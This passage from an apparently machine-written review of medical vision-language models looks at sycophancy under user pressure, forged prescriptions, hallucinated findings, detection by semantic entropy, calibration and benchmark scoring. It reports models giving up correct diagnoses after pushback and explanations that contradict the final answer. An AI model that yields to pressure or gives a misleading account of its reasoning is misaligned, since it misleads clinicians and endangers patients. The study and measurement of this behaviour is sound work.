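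- The researchers kept only questions on which pressure had already changed a model's answer, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions. Some questions are also badly formed, including one that offers "yes" twice among its four options.

### A forged prescription

In a real conversation, users can push back over several messages and attach documents. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 400 yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD. After each correct answer, a scripted user insisted on the opposite up to ten times. In half the conversations, the user also attached an image of a forged prescription with placeholder names and only "YES" or "NO" in the diagnosis field.

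The models changed 80% of their correct answers. MedGemma 4B changed 99.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-VL-8B changed 54%. About two-thirds of all changes came after the first objection.

The forged prescription had opposite effects on two models. When the user claimed no authority, it raised the share of answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned, from 46% to 90%. When the user cited radiologists, it lowered Qwen3-VL's share from 78% to 51%, perhaps because the forgery was so crude that it undermined the user's claim. A realistic forgery might have been more persuasive.

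In 915 conversations, a model rejected the prescription in words and gave the correct answer, but in 40% of them it later changed that answer. In one reply, Qwen3-VL wrote that the scan clearly showed both kidneys but still answered "No". A doctor who read only the explanation would misjudge the answer. This mismatch between explanation and answer may be less common in larger models trained to reason. Ahmed and colleagues cite *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) as finding that such models rarely give in to pressure in the final answer but not in the explanation.

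### Is there a trade-off with visual grounding?

Aranya and Desai (2026) claim in *To Agree or To Be Right?* that models with better visual grounding are more sycophantic. They tested six models with seven or eight billion parameters on 1,151 questions. When a model answered correctly, they told it that a senior radiologist, a panel of five radiologists or a clinical guideline supported a different answer.

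They measured grounding by blurring each image slightly and then heavily, and comparing the scores that the model gave to possible next tokens:

$$\text{L-VASE} = H\big(\text{softmax}(1.5\,\ell_{\text{slight}} - 0.5\,\ell_{\text{heavy}})\big)$$

Here ℓ stands for the token scores and *H* is entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours a few tokens. They treat a low L-VASE as a sign of few hallucinations. Their measure of sycophancy gives more weight to answers that the model abandoned after giving them with high confidence:

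$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{p=1}^{3} c_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the model changes answer } i \text{ under pressure } p]$$

*N* is the number of correct answers and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the model's confidence in answer *i*. On VQA-RAD, Qwen3-VL had the best L-VASE (0.31) but never kept its answer under pressure. IDEFICS2 kept 30% of its answers but had a much worse L-VASE (0.71). Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, L-VASE and CCS had a statistically significant rank correlation of −0.53.

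The evidence for a trade-off is weaker than this suggests. The 18 points come from only six models, and the correlation is no longer significant when each model counts once. Part of the correlation may also come from the measures, because a confident model tends to have a low L-VASE and, when it gives in to pressure, a high CCS. On VQA-RAD, the correlation between L-VASE and the plain share of answers kept is only 0.37. LLaVA-1.5 has the worst L-VASE and almost no resistance to pressure, which doesn't fit the pattern.

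Qwen3-VL's result also depends on the test. The model kept none of its answers in this test after a single objection, but in the study by Ahmed and colleagues it kept nearly half after up to ten objections.

### The source of a claim and its place in the prompt

A model may adopt a claim because of who made it or because of where it appears in the prompt. Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Position, Not Provenance*. They asked LLaVA-Med and MedGemma to explain their answers to VQA-RAD questions, then had GPT-4o mini change one clinical detail in each explanation, such as changing an enlarged heart to a normal one, which would reverse the answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the answer that the edited text implied.

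| How the edited text appeared | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| In the place of the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| As "evidence", with an instruction to trust it | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| As "evidence", without that instruction | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| As a senior radiologist's note | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| As a medical student's note | 24.0% | 42.5% |
| As "your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |

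The position of the text affected LLaVA-Med's answers far more than the authority of its source. The model responded similarly to text attributed to a radiologist and to a student, but usually followed text placed where its own reasoning would be. MedGemma showed some deference. Its adoption rate rose by nine points with an instruction to trust the evidence and by nearly four with the radiologist's title. But it adopted almost half of the altered claims even with no instruction and no named authority, so a high adoption rate doesn't prove deference.

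The image made MedGemma somewhat less likely to change its answers. When the researchers replaced it with a grey one, the rate of changed answers rose from 56% to 68%.

### Telling surrender from justified revision

The same experiment shows how a wrong suggestion affects accuracy. MedGemma answered 374 of 521 yes-or-no questions correctly (71.8%) when its own unedited explanation appeared in the prompt as evidence. After the edit, it lost 172 of those correct answers and corrected 46 wrong ones:

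$$\frac{374 - 172 + 46}{521} = \frac{248}{521} = 47.6\%$$

Accuracy fell by 24 points, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the model could tell good suggestions from bad ones. For that we need two rates. Let *w* be the share of correct answers that a model abandons after a wrong suggestion, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects after a correct suggestion. If *a* is the original accuracy, then

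$$\text{accuracy with suggestions} = a(1 - w) + (1 - a)\,c$$

Both *w* and *c* are low for a model that rarely follows suggestions and high for one that follows almost any suggestion. A model that checks suggestions against the image should have a *c* well above its *w*.

With only two possible answers, an edit that reverses a correct answer is a wrong suggestion, and one that reverses a wrong answer is a correct suggestion. MedGemma gave up 172 of 374 correct answers (*w* = 46%) and corrected 46 of 147 wrong ones (*c* = 31%). There is no sign that it could tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, though about a quarter of the edits didn't imply a new answer, which could have distorted the comparison.

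GPT-5 did better with the *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* prompt that suggested the unusual answer for every image. Its accuracies imply a *c* of at least 91% and a *w* of at least 47%. Typical and atypical images came with the same suggestion, so the difference between *c* and *w* suggests that GPT-5 was using the images, but it still gave the suggested answer for many images where that answer was wrong.

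EchoBench also tested whether models accept a correct suggestion after giving a wrong answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 96% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 91%, but GPT-4.1 only 17%. GPT-4.1 corrected itself more often (40%) when the user simply asked whether it was sure. These figures aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's sycophancy rates, because EchoBench gave wrong suggestions with the question and correct ones after the model had answered.

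When Qwen3-VL's first answer was wrong, the user and a forged prescription both agreed with it, yet the model switched to the correct answer in 70% of cases. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the prescription made the model look at the scan again. But the forged prescriptions always supported the wrong answer, so the model's apparent caution could also come from simply contradicting every suspicious document. A prescription with the correct diagnosis would help to distinguish the two explanations.

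### Warnings and their side effects

The simplest remedy is a warning in the system prompt. EchoBench's version tells the model to rely on the image and medical knowledge, and never to accept a user's claim "without verifying it". This lowered GPT-4.1's sycophancy rate from 59% to 35%, but LLaVA-Med's only from 98.8% to 97.8%. Adding two solved examples, one where the model gives in to the user and one where it doesn't, lowered GPT-4.1's rate further, to 34%.

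Yuan and colleagues report that accuracy on neutral questions didn't fall. The more likely side effect is that a model will also reject correct suggestions. The user recommends the wrong option in both of their published examples, so a model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. It would then score well on EchoBench but ignore a user who had correctly noticed an effusion. Telling a model to rely on the image can also backfire if the upload has failed, since a similar instruction made models more likely to describe images they had never received.

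Xu and colleagues proposed a longer prompt called VIPER, which has the model first summarise the medical facts, leaving out opinions, appeals and criticism. The model then answers from that summary and cites visual evidence from the image. On average, VIPER preserved 41% of the answers that models had previously abandoned under pressure, compared with 25% for step-by-step reasoning.

VIPER's benefit is uneven, and the published figures conflict. In the main results, VIPER preserved 94.7% of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers, but the breakdown by type of pressure gives an average of 18.8% for the same model. Across all models, that breakdown averages about 33%. For MedGemma, VIPER preserved 97% of answers under warnings about the consequences of an error, 9% after an expert's rebuke and none when the user named a wrong option, as a mistaken colleague would.

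The researchers attribute VIPER's success to attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its input. Pressure raised the average weight on the user's message from 0.045 to 0.076, and VIPER brought it down to 0.052. Telling the model to focus on the image lowered this weight almost as much, to 0.053, but preserved only about 25% of answers, so attention can't explain most of VIPER's advantage.

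A sentence added to the prompt for another purpose can also change how easily a model gives in to user pressure. To prevent refusals, Ahmed and colleagues tried a system prompt stating that all the documents were synthetic and no real patient was involved. When the user cited radiologists but there was no prescription, this lowered the share of answers that Qwen3-VL abandoned from 78% to 47%, but raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 91% to 98%. When there was a prescription and the user claimed no authority, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share rose from 89% to almost 100%, even though the system prompt had described the prescription as synthetic.

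## Hallucinated findings and how they are detected and reduced

A medical assistant can invent a finding even when nobody has suggested one. Researchers classify these hallucinations by what is wrong with the statement. The table combines categories from MedHallTune (Yan and colleagues) and Med-StepBench (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026). Its examples and consequences are hypothetical.

| What is wrong | Example | Possible consequence |
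|---|---|---|
| The finding is absent | "Small left pleural effusion" in a patient with clear lungs | An unnecessary scan, or a needle in a chest with no fluid to drain |
| The side or organ is wrong | Fluid "on the right" when it is on the left | A doctor prepares to drain the wrong side |
| The measurement is wrong | A 14 mm lung nodule reported as 4 mm | A cancer grows for months before anyone investigates it |
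| The medical fact is false | "Fluid on one side rules out cancer" | The patient skips a test that would have found the cause |
| The conclusion doesn't follow | Haze in both lungs, correctly described, then attributed to one particular infection | Treatment for an infection the patient doesn't have |

Some invented findings start from something real in the image. A PET scan shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. Healthy organs take it up too, and a model may report this normal uptake as a tumour. A model also can't determine a length in millimetres from an image without a scale, so any exact figure it gives is a guess, even if it turns out to be right.

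Missed findings need a separate count because a model can miss a finding by simply not mentioning it. Suppose an X-ray shows an effusion, an enlarged heart and a broken rib, and the model writes only "The heart is enlarged." Its hallucination rate is zero because everything it wrote is true, but it missed two of the three findings. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate just by writing less. For this reason, GREEN, a language model that grades radiology reports, has separate categories for false and missing findings (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *UniVRSE*). An explicit "no effusion" belongs in both counts if the patient has one.

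### Questions about things that aren't there

The simplest test for hallucination is a yes-or-no question about an absent finding. A model that always answers no would pass, so the test also needs images where the finding is present. Questions with a false premise, such as "How large is the effusion?" when there is none, are harder because they assume the finding exists. HALLUCINOGEN, a benchmark from December 2024, used the same idea in prompts to locate or reason about objects that weren't in the picture.

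MedHallTune's test set has 1,128 questions with false premises and 1,110 ordinary ones. In one example, the user asks whether some yellowish fluid in a picture of a leg during surgery is pus. The reference answer is that there is no such fluid. GPT-4o rated each model's answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, detail and clinical risk, with higher risk scores meaning safer answers.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, false premise | Safety, ordinary | Safety, false premise |
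|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.48 | 5.75 | 7.98 | 7.15 |
| o3 | 6.32 | 5.77 | 7.71 | 7.10 |
| Grok-4 | 6.67 | 5.36 | 7.92 | 6.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6.51 | 5.28 | 8.00 | 6.60 |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 6.28 | 5.03 | 7.39 | 5.89 |
| MedGemma 4B | 4.39 | 3.75 | 6.87 | 5.07 |
| Med-Flamingo | 4.69 | 3.01 | 6.00 | 4.08 |

All seven models did worse when the question had a false premise. Among the models that Yan and colleagues examined by error type, invented objects caused the most trouble, with an average accuracy score of 4.75, compared with 5.08 for wrong descriptions of real objects and 5.38 for false medical knowledge. The newest frontier models tested date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how their successors would perform.

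LLaVA-Med's scores are surprisingly close to those of much larger models, but the evaluation method may have favoured it. Some of the images come from LLaVA-Med's own training data, and GPT-4o's scoring instructions included a LLaVA-Med answer as an example. The safety scale's top scores also require an answer to outline all potential risks, so a wrong answer with many warnings could score better than the same answer without them. Still, two people with medical training ranked a sample of 600 answers much as GPT-4o did, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.88.

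### False statements at each stage of reading a scan

Med-StepBench tests models on the stages a doctor goes through when reading a scan. Nguyen and colleagues used 12,500 PET/CT cancer scans from a Vietnamese hospital. They took true statements from the reports and altered some, for example by changing a tumour's size or naming a different disease. The model has to judge whether each statement fits the image. The statements are in Vietnamese and English, and doctors checked the translation.

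The benchmark has 1,011,847 image-statement pairs, but 97% belong to the first stage, which only tests whether an organ appears in the image. The table shows F1 scores for detecting false statements in English. The last row is calculated from the dataset's mix of true and false statements.

| Model | Locating organs | Finding lesions | Describing lesions | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
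| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Med-Flamingo | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Calling every statement false | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that performance falls as the reasoning becomes more complex. The results look worse than that when compared with the last row, which shows a program that rejects everything. After the first stage, even the best models barely beat this program or do worse. GPT-4o caught 85% of the false descriptions of lesions, but its F1 score implies that it also rejected about 60% of the true ones.

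GPT-4o's scores in Vietnamese were within 0.01 of its English ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's diagnosis score fell from 0.73 to 0.69. The researchers tested LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo only in English.

Models caught fewer false statements when a plausible explanation accompanied them. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88% without an explanation and 70% with one written by a doctor. Med-Flamingo caught 84% without an explanation and 24% with one written by a language model.

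### Counting false claims in a free answer

A model that can't recognise a false statement won't necessarily write one, so researchers also check free answers claim by claim. Liao and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to split each answer into separate claims and compare them with the reference answer. If an answer makes *n* claims and *h* of them conflict with the reference or lack support in it, its hallucination rate is

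$$\alpha_h = \frac{h}{n}$$

Claims that only add information go in a separate category. The table shows the average rate on two sets of questions and two sets of chest X-ray reports.

| Model | VQA-RAD | PathVQA | CheXpert Plus reports | IU X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 35.3% | 40.1% | 25.4% | 9.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 33.0% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 52.6% | 60.7% | 75.2% | 71.6% |

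These rates depend on which findings the radiologist's report includes. DeepSeek-V3 isn't given the image, so it may count a correct claim as a hallucination if the report omits that finding. The distinction between unsupported and additional claims is also unclear, and DeepSeek-V3 classified 44% of MedGemma's claims in the IU X-ray reports as additional. MedGemma's low hallucination rate of 9.6% may partly reflect that classification.

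### Asking the same question many times

A hospital can't compare an answer with the correct one, because it doesn't have the correct one yet. It can ask the model the same question several times at a high temperature and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. A program first groups answers with the same meaning, such as "no effusion" and "the lungs are free of fluid". Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If a share *p*<sub>i</sub> of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy is

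$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose seven of ten answers report fluid on the left and three report none:

$$H = -0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61$$

*H* is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. If all ten answers mean the same thing, *H* = −1 × ln 1 = 0. If all ten differ in meaning, *H* = ln 10, or about 2.30.

Entropy measures how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are correct. If a patient has an effusion and the model outputs "no effusion" ten times, the entropy is zero and the error passes as a reliable answer. This can easily happen when the wording of the question makes one answer likely whatever the image shows. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o confidently but wrongly called a scan a "Noncontrast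 MRI", and the entropy was too low for the filter to catch the error.

Liao and colleagues used AUC to measure how well semantic entropy separates correct answers from hallucinated ones. AUC is the probability that a random correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a random hallucinated one, so chance is 50%. On open VQA-RAD questions, the AUC was 72% for MedGemma and 73% for LLaVA-Med. On MIMIC-Diff-VQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, it was 52% for MedGemma, barely above chance.

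### Adding noise to the image

To catch more of the consistent errors, Liao and colleagues developed vision-amplified semantic entropy, which they later extended to whole reports in *UniVRSE*. The program also asks the question about a noisy copy of the image. If *P*(*c*) is the share of answers with meaning *c* for the original image and *P*′(*c*) the share for the noisy one, it computes

$$P_{\text{dis}} = \text{softmax}\big((1+\lambda)P - \lambda P'\big)$$

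and then takes the entropy of *P*<sub>dis</sub>. Softmax turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much the noisy image counts.

Suppose a model answers "no effusion" all ten times for the original X-ray. If it answers "no" five times and "yes" five times for the noisy copy, the answer evidently depended on the image, and the formula gives an entropy of 0.37. If it answers "no" nine times and "yes" once, the noise made little difference, and the entropy rises to 0.54. Ordinary semantic entropy would be zero in both cases.

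The method can still miss errors that persist when noise is added to the image. If all ten answers about the noisy image are also "no effusion", they share one meaning, and the entropy is zero again.

The gains are modest. On VQA-RAD, AUC rose from 71.9% to 76.3% for MedGemma and from 72.9% to 74.3% for LLaVA-Med. On MIMIC-Diff-VQA, MedGemma's AUC stayed at 52%. For reports, the program turns each claim into its own question and repeats the procedure, which raised MedGemma's AUC on IU X-ray from 57.8% to 63.1%.

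Newer methods try to detect or reduce hallucinations more precisely or with less computation. *VIHD* (2026) finds the layers of the language model that depend most on the image and intervenes on the visual information there. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) proposes a check that needs three passes through the model instead of 20 or more sampled answers.

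### Whether the model's confidence means anything

A doctor might prefer a probability to an entropy score. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. To measure calibration, researchers sort *n* answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

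where *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in bin *b*. An error of 0.30 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 30 percentage points on average.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open general-purpose models on radiology questions and measured confidence by how well 20 sampled answers agreed. All eight were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average confidence of 94% but was right 61% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter version was right slightly more often (65%), but its average confidence was about the same (95%). Asking the models to reason step by step helped little or not at all.

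Platt scaling, a simple correction, worked much better. It uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that maps the model's confidence to its actual accuracy. For open questions where the models stated their own confidence, it cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.04. However, it can't change how the answers rank by confidence, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does after the correction.

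Byun and colleagues added a hallucination score, which measures how much an answer depends on the image. The score can make a confident but poorly grounded answer rank lower. For Qwen3-VL-8B on open questions, the probability of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one rose from 64% to 75%. The average gain across all eight models was about five percentage points.

Another approach is to have the model score answer options instead of writing an answer. In *MedJev*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3.5-4B to read the image, question and options in a single pass and give each option a score, which softmax converts into a probability. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, and the model ran six times as fast. Some of the accuracy gain probably came from training on questions from the same four benchmarks, since the baseline was Qwen3.5-4B as released.

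Zhang and colleagues' main experiments measure MedJev's accuracy and speed, not whether its probabilities are calibrated. The probabilities add up to 1 even when none of the options is right or the image is unreadable.

Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, tested calibration in a similar model. They compared it with a version that was trained on the same images but wrote its answers as text.

| Task | Calibration error, written answers | Calibration error, OmniMed-Jev |
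|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Counting blood cells | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Heart and retina measurements | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The two versions were about equally accurate, except that the one with written answers counted cells better. Tang and Chen acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the format from that of OmniMed-Jev's richer training signal. They also had to reconstruct the written-answer version's probabilities from the likelihood of each possible answer text, and this failed completely for cell counts.

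OmniMed-Jev's calibration error of 0.01 on chest X-rays doesn't show that its probability of an effusion is reliable in patients who have one. Each X-ray comes with 14 yes or no questions, and most of the findings are probably absent in any one patient, so a model can be right, and justifiably confident, most of the time by answering no. OmniMed-Jev's F1 score for these findings was only 0.56, and Tang and Chen didn't measure calibration for each finding separately. When the researchers removed the correct option from a classification question, the model chose a plausible alternative.

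### Training on corrected examples and retrieving similar cases

Unlike detection, fine-tuning changes the model to reduce its errors. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Med v1.5 on MedHallTune's conversations, in which the assistant corrects false premises. On questions with false premises, the model's accuracy score rose from 5.03 to 5.92 and its safety score from 5.89 to 7.23. Its accuracy score on ordinary questions also rose, from 6.28 to 6.67, so it hadn't simply learned to deny everything.

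The gain was largest for invented objects (4.69 to 6.25) and small for false medical knowledge (5.40 to 5.72). This makes sense if the training mainly taught the model that a question can mention something that isn't there. The model may also have learned to recognise how GPT-4o words a misleading question, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test questions.

The improvement was about the same size when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the scoring, but the comparison with frontier models changed. On questions with false premises, GPT-4o rated the fine-tuned LLaVA-Med above GPT-5 for accuracy (5.92 to 5.75), while Claude rated it slightly below (5.86 to 5.97).

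Results on other benchmarks were mixed. LLaVA-Med's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 82.5% on closed VQA-RAD questions, but only from 64.0% to 65.9% on closed PathVQA questions. Yan and colleagues' results also show InternVL2.5 falling from 45.5% to 38.1% on open SLAKE questions and from 57.9% to 50.7% on OmniMedVQA. These losses are larger than the only exception they mention to the general improvement, a tiny loss for one model on SLAKE.

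Retrieval adds information to the prompt instead of changing the model. MMed-RAG, from 2024, for example, looks up reports of similar images and gives them to the model with the question. Nguyen and colleagues tested this approach on Med-StepBench, retrieving medical documents and cases from other patients. The table shows F1 scores without and with the retrieved material.

| Model | Finding lesions | Describing lesions | Diagnosis |
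|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.63 → 0.52 |
| Med-Flamingo | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.59 | 0.59 → 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.65 |

Giving a model another patient's report has no consistent benefit. The report can describe what a disease usually looks like, but it can't give the size of the current patient's tumour. Changing the image sometimes helped more. Overlaying the PET scan on the CT scan, as doctors do, instead of supplying the two separately raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for locating organs from 0.81 to 0.98.

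### The cost of leaving questions unanswered

A hospital can also set the software to withhold answers that look unreliable. Wienholt and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 706 radiology questions. They asked each question 15 times and discarded it if the semantic entropy of the answers, a measure of how much they differ in meaning, was above a threshold.

At the strict threshold, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but it answered only 334 of the 706 questions and got about 79 of those wrong. GPT-4.1 answered 499 questions. The paper reports that its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.8%, but the results for the two datasets that make up the total imply about 68%.

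Much of the improvement came from skipping difficult kinds of question. On the 500 VQA-Med benchmark questions, GPT-4o kept 114 of 125 about the type of scan, but only 11 of 125 about abnormalities. If its accuracy on each kind of question had stayed the same, the change in mix alone would have raised its score from 59.0% to 72.6%. The actual score was 79.0%, so the mix explains about two-thirds of the gain. GPT-4o correctly answered four of the 11 abnormality questions it kept. GPT-4.1 kept 31 and got three right, a lower rate than before filtering.

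The strict threshold also allows substantial disagreement among the answers to a question. Wienholt and colleagues set it at 0.3 using base-10 logarithms, which equals about 0.69 nats. A question whose answers split seven to three has an entropy of 0.61 nats and would pass. With 15 answers to a yes-or-no question, the filter would reject only an eight-to-seven split. The procedure cost about $0.72 per question, mostly for comparing the meanings of the answers.

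Withholding an answer can also affect the doctor's decision. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model predicted three possible causes from the chest X-ray and other patient data. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the software hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong or hidden.

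| Situation | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed ones as when they saw wrong predictions. Some may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with two points higher among those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference.

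## How answers are scored and what benchmark results mean

Many of the accuracy figures for medical vision-language models come from three public datasets. VQA-RAD and SLAKE contain radiology images, and PathVQA contains pathology images. A score on any of them depends on the model, the questions and the rule used to mark the answers.

### The three datasets

| Dataset | Images | Questions | Source of the questions | Closed questions |
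|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 315 | 3,515 | 15 clinical trainees | 58% |
| SLAKE | 642 | 14,028 (about 7,000 in English) | Doctors, partly from a preset list | 40% |
| PathVQA | 4,998 | 32,799 | Software, from captions | 50% |

*A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) introduced VQA-RAD, which uses one image per patient from an online archive of teaching cases. Medical students and clinical fellows wrote questions as they would ask a colleague, then reworded each other's questions. They could see captions because many were still learning to read such images. Most of the closed questions have yes-or-no answers, which are almost equally common, so a program that always gives the same answer is right about half the time.

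SLAKE's questions are more uniform. According to the survey *Medical Visual Question Answering* (2021), experienced doctors chose preset questions or reworded them, and SLAKE's creators then balanced the question types. Many of the questions are easy for a person. The samples on Hugging Face's *SLAKE* page include "Does the picture contain liver?" and "What is the main organ in the image?", as well as a question about which diseases are present.

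He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *PathVQA*, wanted to know whether an "AI Pathologist" could pass a specialist exam. They used partly automatic methods to extract images and captions from pathology textbooks, then generated questions from the captions. According to Hugging Face, the sources were two textbooks and an online teaching library.

A single average can hide which kinds of question a model gets right. One of the models that Lau and colleagues trained in 2018 correctly answered 79% of VQA-RAD's open questions about the type of scan and none of those about abnormalities.

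### LLaVA-Med before and after fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med on the closed questions in all three datasets, before and after fine-tuning it on each dataset's training questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, not fine-tuned | 59.2 | 50.2 | 45.7 |
| LLaVA-Med, not fine-tuned | 61.4 | 52.2 | 54.1 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned | 65.1 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
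| LLaVA-Med, fine-tuned | 84.2 | 85.3 | 91.2 |

Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-Med answered six more questions correctly than LLaVA out of 272 on VQA-RAD and eight more out of 416 on SLAKE, differences that could easily be chance. Its lead on PathVQA is too large to be chance, since that test has 3,391 closed questions. But LLaVA scored below 50% on those questions, which need only a yes or no, so some of its replies may have contained neither.

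Fine-tuning then raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy by 23 to 37 points. This gain comes from training on one dataset, where the model learns how questions are phrased, which answers are common and what the images look like. A hospital that downloads LLaVA-Med gets the model without this fine-tuning, and the hospital's X-rays and questions will differ from those in the dataset. The scores from before fine-tuning are therefore a better guide to how the model will perform there.

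LLaVA gained much less from fine-tuning on the same questions, which suggests that medical training had prepared LLaVA-Med to learn from them. But on VQA-RAD and SLAKE, the length of fine-tuning could also explain the difference. After three passes through the training questions, LLaVA-Med had reached only 66.5% on VQA-RAD and 64.2% on SLAKE, about the same as fine-tuned LLaVA. It needed 15 passes to reach 84% and 85%, so the comparison is fair only if LLaVA had as many. Training length is a less likely explanation on PathVQA, where LLaVA-Med was already at 89% after three passes.

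The VQA-RAD figure is also slightly too high, because it is the best of five results for different training lengths, all measured on the test questions. Three more training passes lowered it to 81.3%.

### One finding under several scoring rules

Suppose an X-ray shows fluid around the left lung, the question is "What does this X-ray show?" and the reference answer is "left pleural effusion". The simplest rule for an open question is exact match, which gives a point only if the answer and the reference have the same words in the same order. Li and colleagues used word recall instead:

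$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference words that appear in the answer}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

A third rule, word-overlap F1, also takes the length of the answer into account:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

The table applies all three to four possible answers.

| Answer | Exact match | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
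| Left pleural effusion | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Fluid around the left lung | 0 | 33% | 25% |
| There is no left pleural effusion | 0 | 100% | 67% |
| Possible left or right pleural effusion, pneumonia, pneumothorax or rib fracture | 0 | 100% | 43% |

Recall gives full marks both to an answer that denies the finding and to one that lists nearly everything that could be wrong with a chest. Adding words to an answer can never lower its recall, so recall favours long answers. F1 penalises the extra words, but it still scores the denial far above the correct answer written in plain English.

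Measuring accuracy avoids these problems for closed questions, because the program only has to identify which permitted answer the model gave. The program can still get this wrong. For example, "Fluid is present" correctly answers "Is there fluid around the left lung?", but a program that searches for the word "yes" won't recognize the answer.

Measures of text similarity are meant to compare meaning. Moor and colleagues evaluated Med-Flamingo with one that turns the words of both texts into vectors and matches the closest pairs, so "fluid" can earn some credit for "effusion". But "no" is only one word in a six-word answer, so an answer that wrongly denies an effusion would probably still score well. Moor and colleagues warn that the measure likely misses fine medical details. On their exam-style questions, it gave OpenFlamingo's zero-shot answers the highest score (0.512) and Med-Flamingo's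 few-shot answers one of the lowest (0.431), although doctors rated the two about equally.

Lau and colleagues found an even worse mismatch with BLEU, a measure designed for machine translation. On closed VQA-RAD questions, a program that always answered "no" had the best BLEU score, 0.832, but was right 49% of the time. The most accurate model was right 61% of the time but scored 0.168.

An AI judge, such as the one Wienholt and colleagues used in their study of entropy filters, should accept "fluid around the left lung" and reject an answer that denies the fluid, but the result depends on which model does the judging. *RadRef* (2026) scores X-ray reports without a reference, using a vision-language model to estimate which findings the image shows. Its ranking of reports agreed with radiologists' in 73% of comparisons when that model was MedGemma 27B, but in 43%, no better than chance, when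 it was MedGemma 4B.

A clinician can also judge how useful an answer is and give partial credit. When Lau and colleagues marked answers by hand, they gave "right lung" half a point if the question asked which lobe contained a lesion and the reference was "right upper lobe", but a full point if the question asked only where the lesion was.

None of these rules necessarily separates harmless errors from dangerous ones. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) adds this distinction to 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist labelled the options that would be unsafe or high-risk, and a second radiologist independently did the same. The benchmark can therefore measure both how often a model picks a dangerous option and how often it answers correctly.

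### When exact match and doctors disagree

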